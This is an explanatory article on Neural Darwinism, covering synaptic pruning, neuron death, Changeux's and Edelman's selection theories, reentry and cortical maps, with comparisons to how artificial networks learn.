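# Neural Darwinism and the question of self-serving parts in brains and trained networks

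## Overproduction, pruning and the idea of selection in the brain

Neural Darwinism is the idea that a brain adapts to its world roughly as a species does. The brain first produces more variety than it needs, and experience then keeps some of it and weakens or discards the rest. The name comes from the American biologist Gerald Edelman, who argued from the late 1970s that experience selects among groups of neurons. A few years earlier, the French neuroscientist Jean-Pierre Changeux had proposed that experience selects among synapses, the junctions between neurons.

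Competition among living things sometimes produces a member that thrives at the expense of the larger body it belongs to, as a cancer cell does. Both theories raise the question of whether this has ever happened among the parts of a brain, if they compete too. The same question applies to artificial neural networks, because training strengthens some of their connections and weakens others.

### Neurons and synapses

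A neuron is a cell specialised for signalling. Branches called dendrites collect signals from other neurons, and when enough signals arrive at once, the cell fires, sending an electrical pulse down a single long fibre called the axon. At a synapse, where the axon meets another neuron, the pulse usually releases a chemical that makes the next neuron more likely to fire (an excitatory synapse) or less likely (an inhibitory one). In the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, most excitatory synapses sit on spines, which are tiny knobs along the dendrites. Spines are large enough to see under a light microscope, so some studies of synapse numbers count spines instead.

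The number of neurons in a human brain is less settled than most textbooks suggest. The usual figure, 86 billion, is an average of four male brains. Goriely (2024) pointed out in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that four brains only justify placing the average between about 73 and 99 billion. A second study, which used the same method on five elderly women, gave 61 to 73 billion. Roberto Lent, whose group did the second study, nonetheless defended the usual figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). A macaque, the monkey used in much of the research on brain development, has about 6.4 billion neurons, according to Changeux, Goulas and Hilgetag (2020) in *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain*. For the human cortex, the BioNumbers database entry *Number of synapses in cerebral cortex* gives about 20 billion neurons with some 7,000 synapses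 each, or roughly 150 trillion synapses.

Synapses change with use. When one neuron repeatedly helps to make another fire, the synapse between them tends to grow stronger, so the same pulse has a larger effect next time. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed a rule of this kind in 1949, and in the 1970s experimenters found lasting strengthening of synapses in the rabbit hippocampus, a region important for memory. Synapses can also weaken, for instance when the first neuron keeps firing just after the second instead of just before it. A stronger synapse makes its target fire more often, which strengthens the synapse further. Neurons can limit this process, such as by weakening all their synapses together when they fire too much.

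### The early excess

In many regions, the brain forms more synapses early in life than it keeps. For *Synaptic density in human frontal cortex* (1979), the neurologist Peter Huttenlocher counted synapses in the brains of 21 people who had died at ages from newborn to 90. Density at birth was already in the adult range. It peaked at one to two years, about 50% above the adult average, and fell between the ages of 2 and 16.

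Huttenlocher had little evidence of when synaptic density stops falling, since only one of his brains came from someone between 15 and 32. In *Extraordinary neoteny of synaptic spines in the human prefrontal cortex*, Petanjek, Judaš and colleagues (2011) studied a larger set of brains, from newborn to 91 years. They counted spines on two kinds of neuron in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and self-control. Spine density peaked between the ages of two and a half and nine, depending on the layer, at two to three times the adult level. It did not settle at the adult level until about age 30.

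These studies' estimates of the excess differ. A 50% excess over the adult level means losing a third of the peak density, while a two- to threefold excess means losing half to two thirds. *The synaptic hypothesis of schizophrenia version III*, a review, puts the fall from childhood through adolescence at about 40%. Differences in method may explain part of the variation. Huttenlocher measured synapses per volume of tissue, which can fall without any loss of synapses if the tissue around them expands. Petanjek and colleagues measured spines per length of dendrite, on neurons whose dendrites reach roughly their adult length in the third year of life, so growth is less likely to explain their result.

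Macaques show the same rise and fall on a faster schedule. Wildenberg, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Isochronic development of cortical synapses in primates and mice*, used electron microscopy, which can resolve individual synapses, on the visual cortex of three monkeys. In the upper layers they found 0.31 spine synapses per micrometre of dendrite at 7 days old, 2.44 at 75 days and 0.86 at 3,000 days, or about eight years. Each figure comes from one animal, though the differences are large. In mice, spine synapses kept increasing for about the first hundred days, and the count dropped only in animals about a year and a half old. Not every mammal's cortex, therefore, shows a large surplus in infancy followed by a decline, at least in total synapse counts.

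Wildenberg and colleagues concluded that genes probably control the timing of synapse gain and loss more than experience does, because synapse numbers rose and fell at similar ages in two species with very different lives. That is a reasonable reading of the timing, but genes could determine when synapses are lost and how many, while activity determines which ones. Changes in which neurons supply the synapses may also not show up in total counts. A muscle fibre in a newborn mammal typically receives axons from several neurons and ends up with one. The remaining axon can add synapses as the others withdraw, so the number of competing axons falls while the number of synapses does not. *Elimination of synapses in the developing nervous system* (1980) suggested that this reduction in the number of axons on each target cell may be a general feature of neural development.

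To test whether experience affects which synapses survive, researchers have to watch individual synapses. Jaichandar Subramanian, Elly Nedivi and colleagues followed the same spines for weeks in the visual cortex of living mice kept in either normal light or darkness, as MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reported in 2019. To the team's surprise, new spines appeared, and mostly disappeared again, at the same rate in both conditions, but light affected which synapses became permanent. A synapse stabilises when it accumulates a scaffolding protein called PSD95, and this happened much more often in the light. Light had no such effect in mice without the gene for another protein, CPG15. When the team supplied CPG15 to normal mice in the dark, PSD95 accumulated as though the animals could see.

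### The death of surplus neurons

Brains overproduce whole neurons as well. About half of the sensory and motor neurons that reach skin or muscle die while forming provisional synapses there, according to *Control of adult neurogenesis by programmed cell death in the mammalian brain*. Experimenters can rescue them by adding target tissue or supplying the right growth factor. The standard explanation is that neurons compete for a survival chemical, which the target releases in limited amounts. Those that get too little die, which matches the number of neurons to the size of the target. *Electrical activity controls area-specific expression of neuronal apoptosis* reports that up to half of newly formed neurons in the rodent cortex die shortly after birth. But biologists developed the competition explanation for nerves outside the brain, and it fits the cortex less well.

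*Elimination of Neurons from the Lateral Geniculate Nucleus of Rhesus Monkeys* (Williams and Rakic, 1988) provides the best primate count of neuron loss. This nucleus, which relays signals from the eye to the visual cortex, has about 2.2 million neurons before the 48th day of gestation and about 1.43 million by day 105, some two months before birth. For much of that time it loses an average of 800 neurons an hour. The optic nerve also loses axons. *Overproduction and elimination of retinal axons in the fetal rhesus monkey* (1983) reports 2.85 million in fetuses and 1.2 million in adults.

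In the monkey, these neurons die in the womb, before the animal has seen anything and before the nucleus has established its connections with the cortex. Visual experience therefore cannot determine which neurons survive, and the neurons are not losing a competition for places in the cortex. Selection by experience would produce a surplus followed by a loss, but other processes produce the same pattern.

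### Selection and instruction

Someone who needs shoes can try on pairs in a shop until one fits, or have a shoemaker measure the foot and cut the leather to match. Trying on pairs is an example of selection, a process that keeps or strengthens some members of a varied population according to their properties, whether or not they reproduce. The shoemaker's method is an example of instruction, in which a signal specifies how to alter a part. The two processes differ in whether the right variant already existed when the signal arrived. Both can produce the same well-fitting shoe, so a good fit alone is not evidence for either.

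The immune system is the classic example of a process that looked like instruction but turned out to be selection. Antibodies are proteins that lock onto foreign molecules, or antigens, and the body can make them against substances that no ancestor ever met, including newly invented chemicals. In 1940 the chemist Linus Pauling proposed that the antigen acts as a mould and the antibody folds itself to match. Clonal selection, a theory the Australian immunologist Macfarlane Burnet published in 1957, replaced this one. The body makes a huge number of white blood cells in advance, each with receptors of its own largely random shape. An antigen sticks to the few cells whose receptors happen to fit and causes them to divide repeatedly, without supplying any information about how to build an antibody. Their descendants release the same receptor as antibody. As the cells divide, they also mutate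 their antibody genes at a high rate, and the descendants that fit better multiply most.

Edelman shared the 1972 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine with the British biochemist Rodney Porter for working out the chemical structure of antibodies, and his laboratory published the complete amino-acid sequence of one in 1969. Different antibodies turned out to have different sequences in the region that binds the antigen. That is what one would expect if cells make different antibodies from the start, but not if a single kind of chain folds around whichever antigen is present. When Edelman moved on to the brain, he saw a similar problem. An animal has to recognise unlabelled objects and situations that its genes could not have listed.

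In *Brain Evolution and Development*, Cziko also argues from the size of the genome. The human genome has about 3.5 billion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA, and even the modest estimate of 150 trillion cortical synapses comes to more than 40,000 synapses per letter, so the genome cannot contain a list of connections. Genetically identical water fleas support this on a small scale, since they have the same number of neurons in the eye but differ in the number of synapses and the pattern of branches. This variation gives selection something to act on, but it does not show that selection produces the wiring, because a short rule such as "grow towards this chemical" can also specify many connections without listing them.

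A white blood cell whose receptor fits an antigen leaves many descendants with the same receptor. This has no obvious counterpart in the brain, since neurons, as Cziko notes, rarely divide. The definition of selection above leaves out reproduction so that a brain can count as selective without it. Whether such a process should be called "Darwinian" is a separate dispute.

### How an artificial network learns

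An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by connections with numerical weights. A weight, roughly like a synapse's strength, sets how much one unit's output affects the next. Engineers usually start with random weights and improve them by gradient descent. A program runs the network on some examples and computes the error, a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. It then calculates how much the error would change if each weight alone went up slightly, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Calculating each weight's effect on the error is an answer to what researchers call the credit assignment problem. The new weight is w − η × ∂E/∂w, where E is the error, ∂E/∂w is the slope of the error with respect to that weight, and η is a small number that sets the step size. If raising a weight by 0.001 would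 raise the error by 0.002, the slope is 2, and with η at 0.01 the weight goes down by 0.02. The program repeats this many times. This appears to be instruction, because each weight receives a signal specifying which way to move and how far.

### Four tests for a part

People who call a part of a brain or a network "selfish" may mean any of several different things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others. Four questions help to separate these meanings.

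One test for a self-serving part is whether it is self-perpetuating, meaning that its own activity helps to keep it in existence. Neurons that time an animal's breathing would pass if firing at every breath kept their synapses strong, even though they keep the animal alive. Because use strengthens synapses, a great many parts of any brain probably pass, so the test is weak.

One question is whether the part harms the animal as a whole. After an injury, a loop of neurons might keep itself firing and keep a person awake at night with a phantom hum. The loop does harm, but it may be a malfunction with no history of competition behind it. Showing harm requires comparing the animal with and without the part, preferably in more than one situation, because a part that does harm in one may help in another.

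A part is self-serving only if it behaves in ways that increase its own persistence or influence at the whole's expense, and it has this behaviour because of that effect. Suppose a hundred circuits compete for synapses, and a few happen to silence their neighbours. A month later, only those few are left because they silenced the others, and the animal sees worse. To establish this in a real brain, a researcher would need to show that circuits differed in how much they silenced others, that this difference affected which ones survived, and that the animal was worse off as a result.

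Even then, the part need not have a goal. It might have only one way of silencing its neighbours, and fail once they stopped responding to it. A part with a goal changes its methods as circumstances change, so if one way of silencing its neighbours is blocked, it finds another. Having a goal does not make a part self-serving either. A circuit that steers a thirsty rat to water by whichever path is open is pursuing a goal, but one that benefits the rat.

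## Changeux's theory that experience selects among synapses

Changeux had already proposed a selective explanation for proteins before he studied brains. As a doctoral student in Paris in the early 1960s, he worked on a bacterial enzyme that a small molecule can switch off by attaching well away from the enzyme's working site. In the model he published in 1965 with Jacques Monod and Jeffries Wyman, the protein flips between a few shapes by itself, and the small molecule attaches to one of them and holds it there. In *The History of Neuroscience in Autobiography*, Changeux calls this a "Darwinian" selection among shapes. It would be instruction if the molecule bent the protein into a new shape as it attached.

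Around 1970 he applied the same idea to the brain. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had shown that early experience affects the visual cortex, and they thought that experience validates connections already laid out by innate processes. Changeux suggested instead that axons first make too many connections, in a variable arrangement, and that network activity then determines which ones last. Others had mentioned competition and loss among growing nerve connections since the Spanish anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal in 1899, but nobody had turned the idea into a general mathematical theory. Changeux attempted this with Philippe Courrège and Antoine Danchin in *A theory of the epigenesis of neuronal networks by selective stabilization of synapses* (1973). "Epigenesis" here means that activity shapes the wiring within limits set by the genes. Biologists now often use "epigenetic" for chemical marks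 on DNA, which play no part in the 1973 theory.

### The states of a synapse

The 1973 paper treats a nervous system as an automaton, a machine that moves between a limited number of states according to fixed rules. Each possible synapse is in one of four states.

| State | Condition of the synapse | What it can become |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual | Could form, but has not yet grown | Labile |
| Labile | Transmits pulses, but only provisionally | Stable or degenerate |
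| Stable | Transmits pulses and lasts | Labile again |
| Degenerate | Has disconnected | Nothing further |

According to *From Analog to Digital Computing* (2022), which Danchin co-wrote, whether a labile synapse stabilises or degenerates depends on its own activity and on the overall activity of the receiving neuron. A neuron's synapses together determine how often it fires, so each synapse's chance of stabilising depends partly on the others.

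Genes set the largest network that could form, the way each neuron turns its inputs into pulses, and the rule by which activity stabilises synapses or lets them degenerate. Changeux called these limits the "genetic envelope". Activity, some of it spontaneous rather than driven by the senses, then determines which of the possible networks the animal develops. Changeux and two co-authors showed mathematically that such a network can acquire, in a finite time, a lasting ability to recognise a particular pattern of incoming signals. The set of surviving connections records a pattern in time, such as a rhythm of pulses, as a pattern in space.

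Changeux and Danchin developed the theory in a 1976 review in *Nature*, *Selective stabilisation of developing synapses as a mechanism for the specification of neuronal networks*. The genome is too small to list every connection, but if activity selects among them, the genes need to encode only the envelope of possible connections. *From Analog to Digital Computing* adds that such a brain could store a practically unlimited number of memories, because each memory corresponds to a path through some 10<sup>15</sup> synapses. This overstates the capacity, because paths that share most of their synapses would interfere with one another. The number of possible paths is therefore only an upper limit on the number of memories.

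The most unusual claim in the theory is that a brain learns by losing connections. Changeux (2012) wrote in *Synaptic Epigenesis and the Evolution of Higher Brain Functions* that "to learn is to eliminate". A degenerate synapse cannot recover, whereas a changed weight in most artificial networks can drift back to its old value if the training data are noisy. The permanent loss of a synapse protects a memory but also uses up connections. Critics therefore object that pruning happens only once, while animals learn all their lives.

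Bourgeois (2005), in *Synaptogenèses et épigenèses cérébrales*, describes several later models in which a synapse can be silent, active, strengthened or depressed, and a depressed synapse can become active again. In others, strength varies continuously and there are no separate states. These models allow for lifelong learning, but they also make selective stabilization harder to distinguish from rival theories. If synapses only grow gradually stronger or weaker, little remains of the distinctive 1973 prediction that learning removes connections for good.

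### Several axons on one muscle fibre

The three authors applied their theory to the junction between nerve and muscle, the simplest synapse and the best understood at the time. In 1970 Redfern had reported three to five nerve endings on each muscle fibre of a newborn rat. In the theory's terms, all these endings are labile at birth, then one becomes stable and the others degenerate. Pierre Benoit, who worked in Changeux's laboratory, later showed that activity at the junction controls the removal of the extra endings in newborn rats. Francis Crépel and Jean Mariani found that each Purkinje cell, a large neuron in the cerebellum, also loses surplus axons as it matures.

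Changeux reports that blocking nerve activity keeps the number of connections to a muscle high, even though the muscle should lose its nerve endings if unused synapses degenerate. A later proposal from his laboratory may explain this. It proposed that the muscle fibre makes a substance which nerve endings need, and stops making it at some point, possibly because the muscle has become active. The endings then compete for what is left. Pulses arriving at an ending start a reaction that turns the substance into a stabilising factor, and the more of this factor an ending has, the faster it makes more. A silenced muscle might keep producing the substance, so the competition might never begin.

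An invented example shows how this could leave a single axon. Axons A, B and C share a fibre and fire 5, 4 and 3 pulses a second. Each ending starts with 10 units of stabilising factor and needs 50 to become permanent. The fibre has 96 units left and releases 24 in each of four rounds. The endings divide each release in proportion to their firing rate multiplied by the amount of factor they already hold. In the first round those products are 50, 40 and 30, so the endings gain 10, 8 and 6 units. A's lead grows with every round, and when the supply runs out A has about 54 units, B 41 and C 30. A stays and the other two degenerate. This result depends on the limited supply as much as on the firing rates, because with enough factor for two more rounds, B would also have passed 50 and the fibre would have kept two axons.

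The example assumes that the most active axon wins, but experiments conflict on this. If it does, A's ending is a self-perpetuating part, because its own firing helped keep it in place. But the fibre needs only one axon and would contract equally well with B, so the animal loses nothing when A wins.

### Different wiring, same behaviour

Ten muscle fibres with three endings each could end up wired in 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, different ways that all leave one axon on every fibre. The 1973 paper makes a general claim of this kind, called the variability theorem, that different learning inputs may produce different wiring but the same behavioural abilities. In a stronger version that Changeux also gives, even the same input may stabilise different connections in different individuals, because chance affects which synapses survive.

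His clearest example is *Poecilia formosa*, a fish that produces genetically identical offspring. Researchers traced the branches of particular motor neurons and found that the patterns differed between identical fish, and even between the left and right sides of one fish, yet all the fish swam the same way. Changeux's other example is that people speak and think alike whether their language areas lie in the left hemisphere, the right or both. This is weaker evidence, because people also differ in their genes.

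Like the water fleas, the fish provide evidence of variation but not of selection, since their branches could have grown partly at random and then stayed where they were. Evidence for selection would have to show that there were more branches early on and that activity removed some of them. If the theorem is true, there is also a limit to what behaviour can reveal about synapses, since two animals that act alike may have kept quite different ones.

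Different upbringings should sometimes produce different abilities as well as different wiring, and Changeux thinks this matters most in humans. Changeux and colleagues note that the human brain grows about fivefold after birth, over 15 years or more. This leaves a long time for language and culture to affect which synapses survive. Changeux cites brain scans of people who never learned to read. They repeated real words as well as readers did, but they had more trouble repeating made-up words and did not activate the same brain areas while doing so. People who learned to read as adults had scans much like those of people who learned as children. Learning to read evidently changes the brain, but scans of this kind cannot resolve synapses, so they cannot show whether it eliminates synapses, adds them or changes their strength.

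### From synapses to thoughts

In *Neuronal Man* (1983), Changeux extended selection from the developing brain to thinking. He took from Hebb the idea that a mental representation is a pattern of activity in a group of cooperating neurons. The brain spontaneously produces many such patterns, each lasting a tenth of a second or less, which Changeux called pre-representations, and keeps those that fit the outside world. In this version of the theory, the variants are patterns of firing, so the brain can keep producing new ones throughout life and learning does not have to eliminate synapses.

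At first, Changeux proposed that a pre-representation survives if it resonates with perception, meaning that the internal pattern matches the one the senses evoke. *Neural networks that learn temporal sequences by selection* (1987), which he wrote with Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Nadal, presents a computer model of this process based on how swamp sparrows learn their song. The network had three layers of neuron clusters. It spontaneously produced sequences of notes, and those that resonated with an incoming song became stable.

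Matching is enough for copying a song, but many tasks give the learner nothing to copy. In 1989 and 1991 Dehaene and Changeux therefore published models in which reward selects among patterns of activity. One part of the network, a "generator of diversity", produces pre-representations. A successful action triggers a reward signal that changes the strength of synapses and stabilises the current pattern, while a punishment destabilises it and restarts the search. The simulated animals passed delayed-response tasks, in which a cue disappears before the animal can act on it. Dehaene and Changeux designed another version for the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where a person has to discover a sorting rule that later changes without warning. Only one pattern is active at a time in these models, so the process is closer to trial and error than to competition within a population.

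In 1998 Dehaene, Michel Kerszberg and Changeux proposed a "global workspace" made of neurons whose long axons link distant areas of the cortex. During effortful tasks, these neurons give many specialised areas access to the same representation. The authors identify this shared access with conscious experience. Their simulation could perform the Stroop task, in which a person names the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Evaluation still affects which representations take over the workspace. But the workspace hypothesis is mainly a theory of consciousness, and it could be true even if the developing brain did not select among synapses.

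### Activity that exists before experience

If pre-representations exist, a brain must produce organised patterns before it meets the things they come to represent. George Dragoi and Susumu Tonegawa reported evidence of this in *Preplay of future place cell sequences by hippocampal cellular assemblies* (2011). Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus that each fire when an animal is in a particular spot, so they fire in sequence as it runs along a track. Dragoi and Tonegawa found that some of a mouse's place cells had already fired in a similar order while it rested, before its first run on the track. One explanation is that the brain used a sequence it already had to represent the new track. However, when Delia Silva, Ting Feng and David Foster looked for such sequences in rats, they found them only after the animals had run the track (*Trajectory events across hippocampal place cells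 require previous experience*, 2015).

Even if the earlier finding is right, adult animals' experience of other places may have shaped the sequences. Brain organoids, which are small clumps of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells, avoid this problem because they have no eyes, ears or body. Tjitse van der Molen, Tal Sharf and colleagues recorded spontaneous activity in them for *Preconfigured neuronal firing sequences in human brain organoids* (2025). Some neurons fired in a consistent order from one burst of activity to the next, while others were more flexible. The team found similar patterns in mouse organoids and in slices of cortex from newborn mice, but not in cultures where they had separated the cortical neurons and let them reconnect. The order therefore seems to come from the way the tissue assembles itself.

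The organoid result supports one premise of Changeux's theory, that organised activity can precede experience. It does not test the rest, since an organoid has no senses or rewards that could keep some sequences and discard others. The result may even suit the view Changeux set out to replace, Hubel and Wiesel's idea that experience only validates wiring already in place. If they were right, one would also expect a reliable order to arise during growth, whereas Changeux needed a variety of patterns for experience to choose from. To separate the two views, an experimenter could record many sequences in a young animal, give it a new experience, and check whether the sequences that happened to fit became more common while the others faded.

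### An artificial network built on the theory

Volzhenin, Changeux and Dumas (2022), in *Multilevel development of cognitive abilities in an artificial neural network*, tried to build these ideas into one working system. Its simulated neurons fire in pulses, as real neurons do, and it learns without gradient descent. Most of its changeable synapses instead follow a local rule, growing stronger or weaker depending on which of the two neurons they connect fires first. A simulated dopamine signal modifies this rule after each right or wrong answer in the connections that control the network's responses.

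The first task was to recognise handwritten digits. One layer of the network picked out edges at six angles, a second passed on the strongest angle in each small area, and a third, of 10 or 20 neurons, learned the digits. The synapses onto the third layer all began at about 70% of their maximum strength. As images arrived, around two thirds of these synapses fell below 25%, which Volzhenin and colleagues counted as elimination, while others rose above 75%. Synapse strengths changed fastest over the first 200 images and levelled off by about 2,000. The trained network classified more than 90% of digits correctly, but only if the neurons feeding the third layer also fired spontaneously, at between 0.1 and 1 pulse a second. With almost no spontaneous firing, or with much more, it recognised little or nothing.

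The team then froze the visual synapses and connected them to a small workspace, which controlled a single motor neuron. The network had to "press a button" for a 1 but not for a 0. In the easier version, the signal to respond came while the digit was still showing, and the network learned the task in fewer than 20 images. In the harder version, the signal came 200 milliseconds after the digit disappeared, so the network had to hold the digit in memory. A workspace of 80 excitatory neurons could not do this, but with 20 inhibitory neurons added, it learned in about 150 images. This result demonstrates a brief working memory for one of two digits. Volzhenin and colleagues treat the harder version as a test of conscious processing, though they acknowledge that researchers dispute the link.

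The network did best on the harder task when a fifth of the workspace neurons were inhibitory and the spontaneous rate was 12 pulses a second. The team points out that theorists predict the same proportion for networks with balanced excitation and inhibition, and that recordings from human cortex show a similar rate. The match in rates is hard to interpret because the visual part of the same model worked only at rates at least eight times lower than the workspace needed, and the best rate there depended on how many neurons the team used.

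The results show that local rules and a general reward signal are enough for these small tasks, and that spontaneous activity can be essential to them. They are weaker evidence on whether learning depends on elimination, because the network never deleted a synapse. The synapses counted as "eliminated" were only weak, and a later run of suitable images could have strengthened them again. A more direct test would compare this network with one that permanently removes its weak synapses and another that starts with few synapses and adds more as it learns.

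## Edelman's theory that experience selects among groups of neurons

Edelman's theory is about which groups of neurons come to influence behaviour, whereas Changeux's is about which synapses survive. In Edelman's theory, a group can lose the competition for influence without losing any of its synapses. Edelman proposed the theory in 1978 and developed it at length in his book *Neural Darwinism* (1987).

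### Variable brains in an unlabelled world

Edelman (1993), in a review also called *Neural Darwinism*, began with two facts that he thought most theories of the brain ignored. One is that individual brains differ greatly. Brains of the same species share a general plan, but the fine wiring, the strength of connections and even the borders between areas vary between animals. The psychologist Karl Lashley noted this variation in 1947 but could not explain it. In *The theory of neural Darwinism*, an interview recorded in 2005, Edelman compared brains to faces, which are broadly alike but differ even between twins. A computer with this much variation in its wiring would not work, yet the animals all learn to behave in ways typical of their species.

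The other fact is that the world comes without labels. Nothing in the light that reaches an eye marks where one object ends and the next begins, or which objects belong together, and the most useful way to group them depends on the animal's needs. Animals can form categories without language. After seeing a few photographs of fish, pigeons can respond correctly to many new ones. Pigeons are unlikely to have evolved a fish detector, so they probably form the category themselves.

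George Reeke, a colleague of Edelman's at Rockefeller University, helped him use this second fact to criticise the artificial intelligence research of the time. A program that manipulates symbols needs somebody to choose the symbols, and Reeke and Edelman (1988) argued in *Real Brains and Artificial Intelligence* that this choice is the part that takes intelligence. They called selection the "only tenable basis" for a theory of how animals form categories. That claim now looks too strong, because networks trained by gradient descent recognise objects in photographs they were not trained on, and some learn useful categories from unlabelled images. The two facts are good evidence that a brain does not run a fixed program on ready-made categories, but selection is not the only alternative.

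### Two rounds of selection

According to Reeke and Edelman, a selective system must start with a varied set of units, which they call a repertoire. The units must encounter the environment many times, and the system must be able to amplify the ones that respond well. In the immune system, amplification occurs when cells multiply, and in Edelman's theory, when synapses grow stronger.

The repertoire has to be large, and its members should not be too specialised. If each group independently has a probability p of responding to any given stimulus, the chance that none of N groups responds is (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. If p is 1 in 10,000, a brain with 10,000 groups would miss about 37% of stimuli, and one with 50,000 groups would miss less than 1%. A higher p also reduces the number of missed stimuli, but groups that respond to almost everything do little to distinguish one stimulus from another.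 Reeke and Edelman therefore favour an intermediate level of specialisation, where several different groups respond more or less well to each stimulus. They call this overlap degeneracy, which means that different structures can do the same job. It also lets a brain keep an ability when it loses one of the groups involved.

The first round, developmental selection, happens mostly before birth and in early life, as neurons divide, migrate, grow branches and die. Much of this depends on cell adhesion molecules, proteins that make cells stick to one another. Genes influence where and when a cell makes these proteins, but so do local conditions and, later, the neurons' own activity. Two embryos with the same genes therefore develop the same brain areas in the same places, but the fine wiring within those areas differs. Edelman calls the resulting collection of varied groups of neurons the primary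 repertoire.

Some of this first round produces variety without selecting anything. Edelman describes cell death in certain populations as random, so it would not favour one kind of neuron over another. Selection begins only when a trait of a neuron or branch, such as how well its activity matches its neighbours', affects whether it survives.

The second round, experiential selection, continues throughout life and mostly does not change the anatomy. When an animal meets a stimulus, some groups respond better than others. Synapses within and between those groups strengthen while others weaken, so the same groups are more likely to respond when similar signals arrive again. These groups form the secondary repertoire. Because learning here does not eliminate connections, as it does in Changeux's 1973 theory, an animal can keep learning and can reverse what it has learned. The drawback is that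 experiential selection looks a lot like the strengthening of synapses that Hebb described. Edelman's main addition is the claim that experience acts on whole populations of synapses and selects groups of neurons.

### Reentry

The cortex processes a single object in many areas at once. A rolling orange activates neurons that respond to colour in one area, shape in another and movement in a third. Many of these areas are maps, in which neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring points on the retina or the skin. No master area seems to collect the results, yet a person sees one orange. Neuroscientists call the question of how this happens the binding problem.

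Edelman's solution is reentry, in which maps continuously signal to each other along many parallel connections. When the orange appears, it activates a group in the colour map and another in the shape map together, and the connections between the two groups strengthen. From then on, activity in either group makes the other more likely to fire, and to fire in time with it. Each map therefore affects which groups win in the other, and a group that responds well on its own can still lose if it does not fit with what is happening in the other map.

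Reentry resembles feedback, but Edelman insisted that they differ. A thermostat uses feedback when it compares one measurement with a target and corrects the error. Reentry has no target, no fixed input or output, and no single channel, so neither the colour map nor the shape map holds the right answer that the other has to match. Edelman had earlier made a less strict distinction, writing with Reeke in 1988 that reentry includes feedback but is more general. The distinction matters because an error signal specifies how a part should change, which would bring instruction back into the theory. Anatomy cannot show which kind of signal the brain uses, because the same two-way fibres could carry reentrant signals or, as several later theories propose, predictions in one direction and errors in the other.

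Olaf Sporns, Giulio Tononi and Edelman tested the idea in a simulation with about 50,000 cells. They presented two identical patterns of vertical bars that overlapped but moved in different directions. Within a fraction of a second, the groups that responded to each pattern were firing together, at different moments from the groups that responded to the other. The correlations disappeared when the team disrupted the reentrant connections. So reentry can separate a figure from its background in a model designed around it.

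### Why groups and not single neurons

Edelman allowed that a single neuron might occasionally be the unit of selection, but he thought groups usually are, for several reasons. Cortical neurons have so many connections with their neighbours that one could hardly act alone. Their branches also overlap so widely that it is hard to imagine two-way signalling between a single neuron in one map and a single partner in another. And a group can survive the death of some members, or a few changes in the wrong direction. He estimated that a group contains hundreds to thousands of neurons, though the 1988 article gives a range of 50 to 10,000.

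In parts of the cortex, anatomists can see clusters roughly like the groups Edelman proposed. In a mouse, for example, neurons that respond mainly to the same whisker sit together in a clump called a barrel. But the borders of Edelman's groups move as synapses change, so anatomy alone cannot confirm that the groups exist. He considered their existence the theory's central prediction, and wrote that the theory should be abandoned if that prediction failed.

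### Neurons that fire in step

Recordings from the visual cortex of cats seemed to confirm the prediction. In the late 1980s, Charles Gray and Wolf Singer showed cats a moving bar and recorded the firing of single neurons along with the local field potential, which is the combined electrical activity of the tissue around the electrode. Both rose and fell in step about 40 times a second (40 Hz), and only while the bar was there. Neurons some distance apart could keep in step too, with no average delay between them. When the cats saw two different objects at once, each object had its own pattern of correlated firing. Later experiments found the same synchrony between the two halves of the brain, and it disappeared when experimenters cut the fibres connecting them.

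Edelman took the local synchrony as direct evidence of neuronal groups, and the long-distance synchrony as direct evidence of reentry. The second inference is better supported, because cutting the fibres removed the effect. Local synchrony shows that neighbouring neurons cooperate, but not that groups of them compete or that experience has strengthened the winners, since neurons wired together from birth would also fire in step.

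Other laboratories have since confirmed that the rhythm exists, but its role in binding is much more doubtful. In 2003 Alexander Thiele and Gene Stoner showed monkeys two overlapping sets of stripes, which can look like one moving surface or like two sliding over each other. Neurons in an area that processes motion did not synchronise more when the stripes formed a single surface. In 2010 Supratim Ray and John Maunsell found that the rhythm gets faster as contrast increases. High-contrast and low-contrast parts of the same object would therefore make neurons fire at different frequencies, so a shared rhythm could hardly mark those parts as belonging together. If binding does not depend on this rhythm, Edelman's theory loses its best physiological evidence for what reentry does, although the two-way connections still exist.

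### Maps of the hand

Edelman's other main evidence came from the part of the monkey cortex that maps the surface of the hand. Michael Merzenich, Jon Kaas and colleagues found that this map can change in an adult, for instance after they cut a nerve or repeatedly stimulated one patch of skin. Throughout these changes the borders within the map stayed sharp, no more than one or two cells wide, even though the incoming axons branch over much greater distances. Edelman argued that if neurons competed individually, those responding to different patches of skin would be mixed together near a border. The sharp borders suggest that neighbouring neurons switch from one patch of skin to another as a group.

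In 1987 Pearson, Finkel and Edelman simulated the process. Their network's connections were diffuse at first but already in roughly the right order. As neurons gathered into competing groups, each neuron came to respond to a smaller patch of skin, and the borders stayed sharp as they moved.

A much simpler model produces similar changes without any explicit groups. *Modeling the Somatotopic Map*, a textbook chapter, describes a simulated cortex of 900 neurons with random connections to a hand. At each touch, the program finds the neuron that responds most strongly. It then shifts that neuron's connections towards the place touched, and its neighbours' connections by smaller amounts. After 20,000 touches, the network had an orderly map of the hand. When the touches to the middle finger stopped, the neighbouring fingers took over most of its territory. The chapter suggests that each model neuron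 may stand for something like one of Edelman's groups, so this does not refute him, but it does make reproducing the maps weak evidence for his account of them. In *Neural Network Simulation of Somatosensory Representational Plasticity*, Grajski and Merzenich (1989) similarly concluded from their own model that the size of an area in the map and the size of the skin patches its neurons respond to are not enough to identify which of the many circuits involved is responsible.

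The monkey results have also become controversial, along with related claims about people, such as the idea that changes in these maps cause pain after an amputation. In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) reexamined the classic studies and disputed that a piece of cortex takes on a new function after an injury. They think it more likely that the injury strengthens existing connections.

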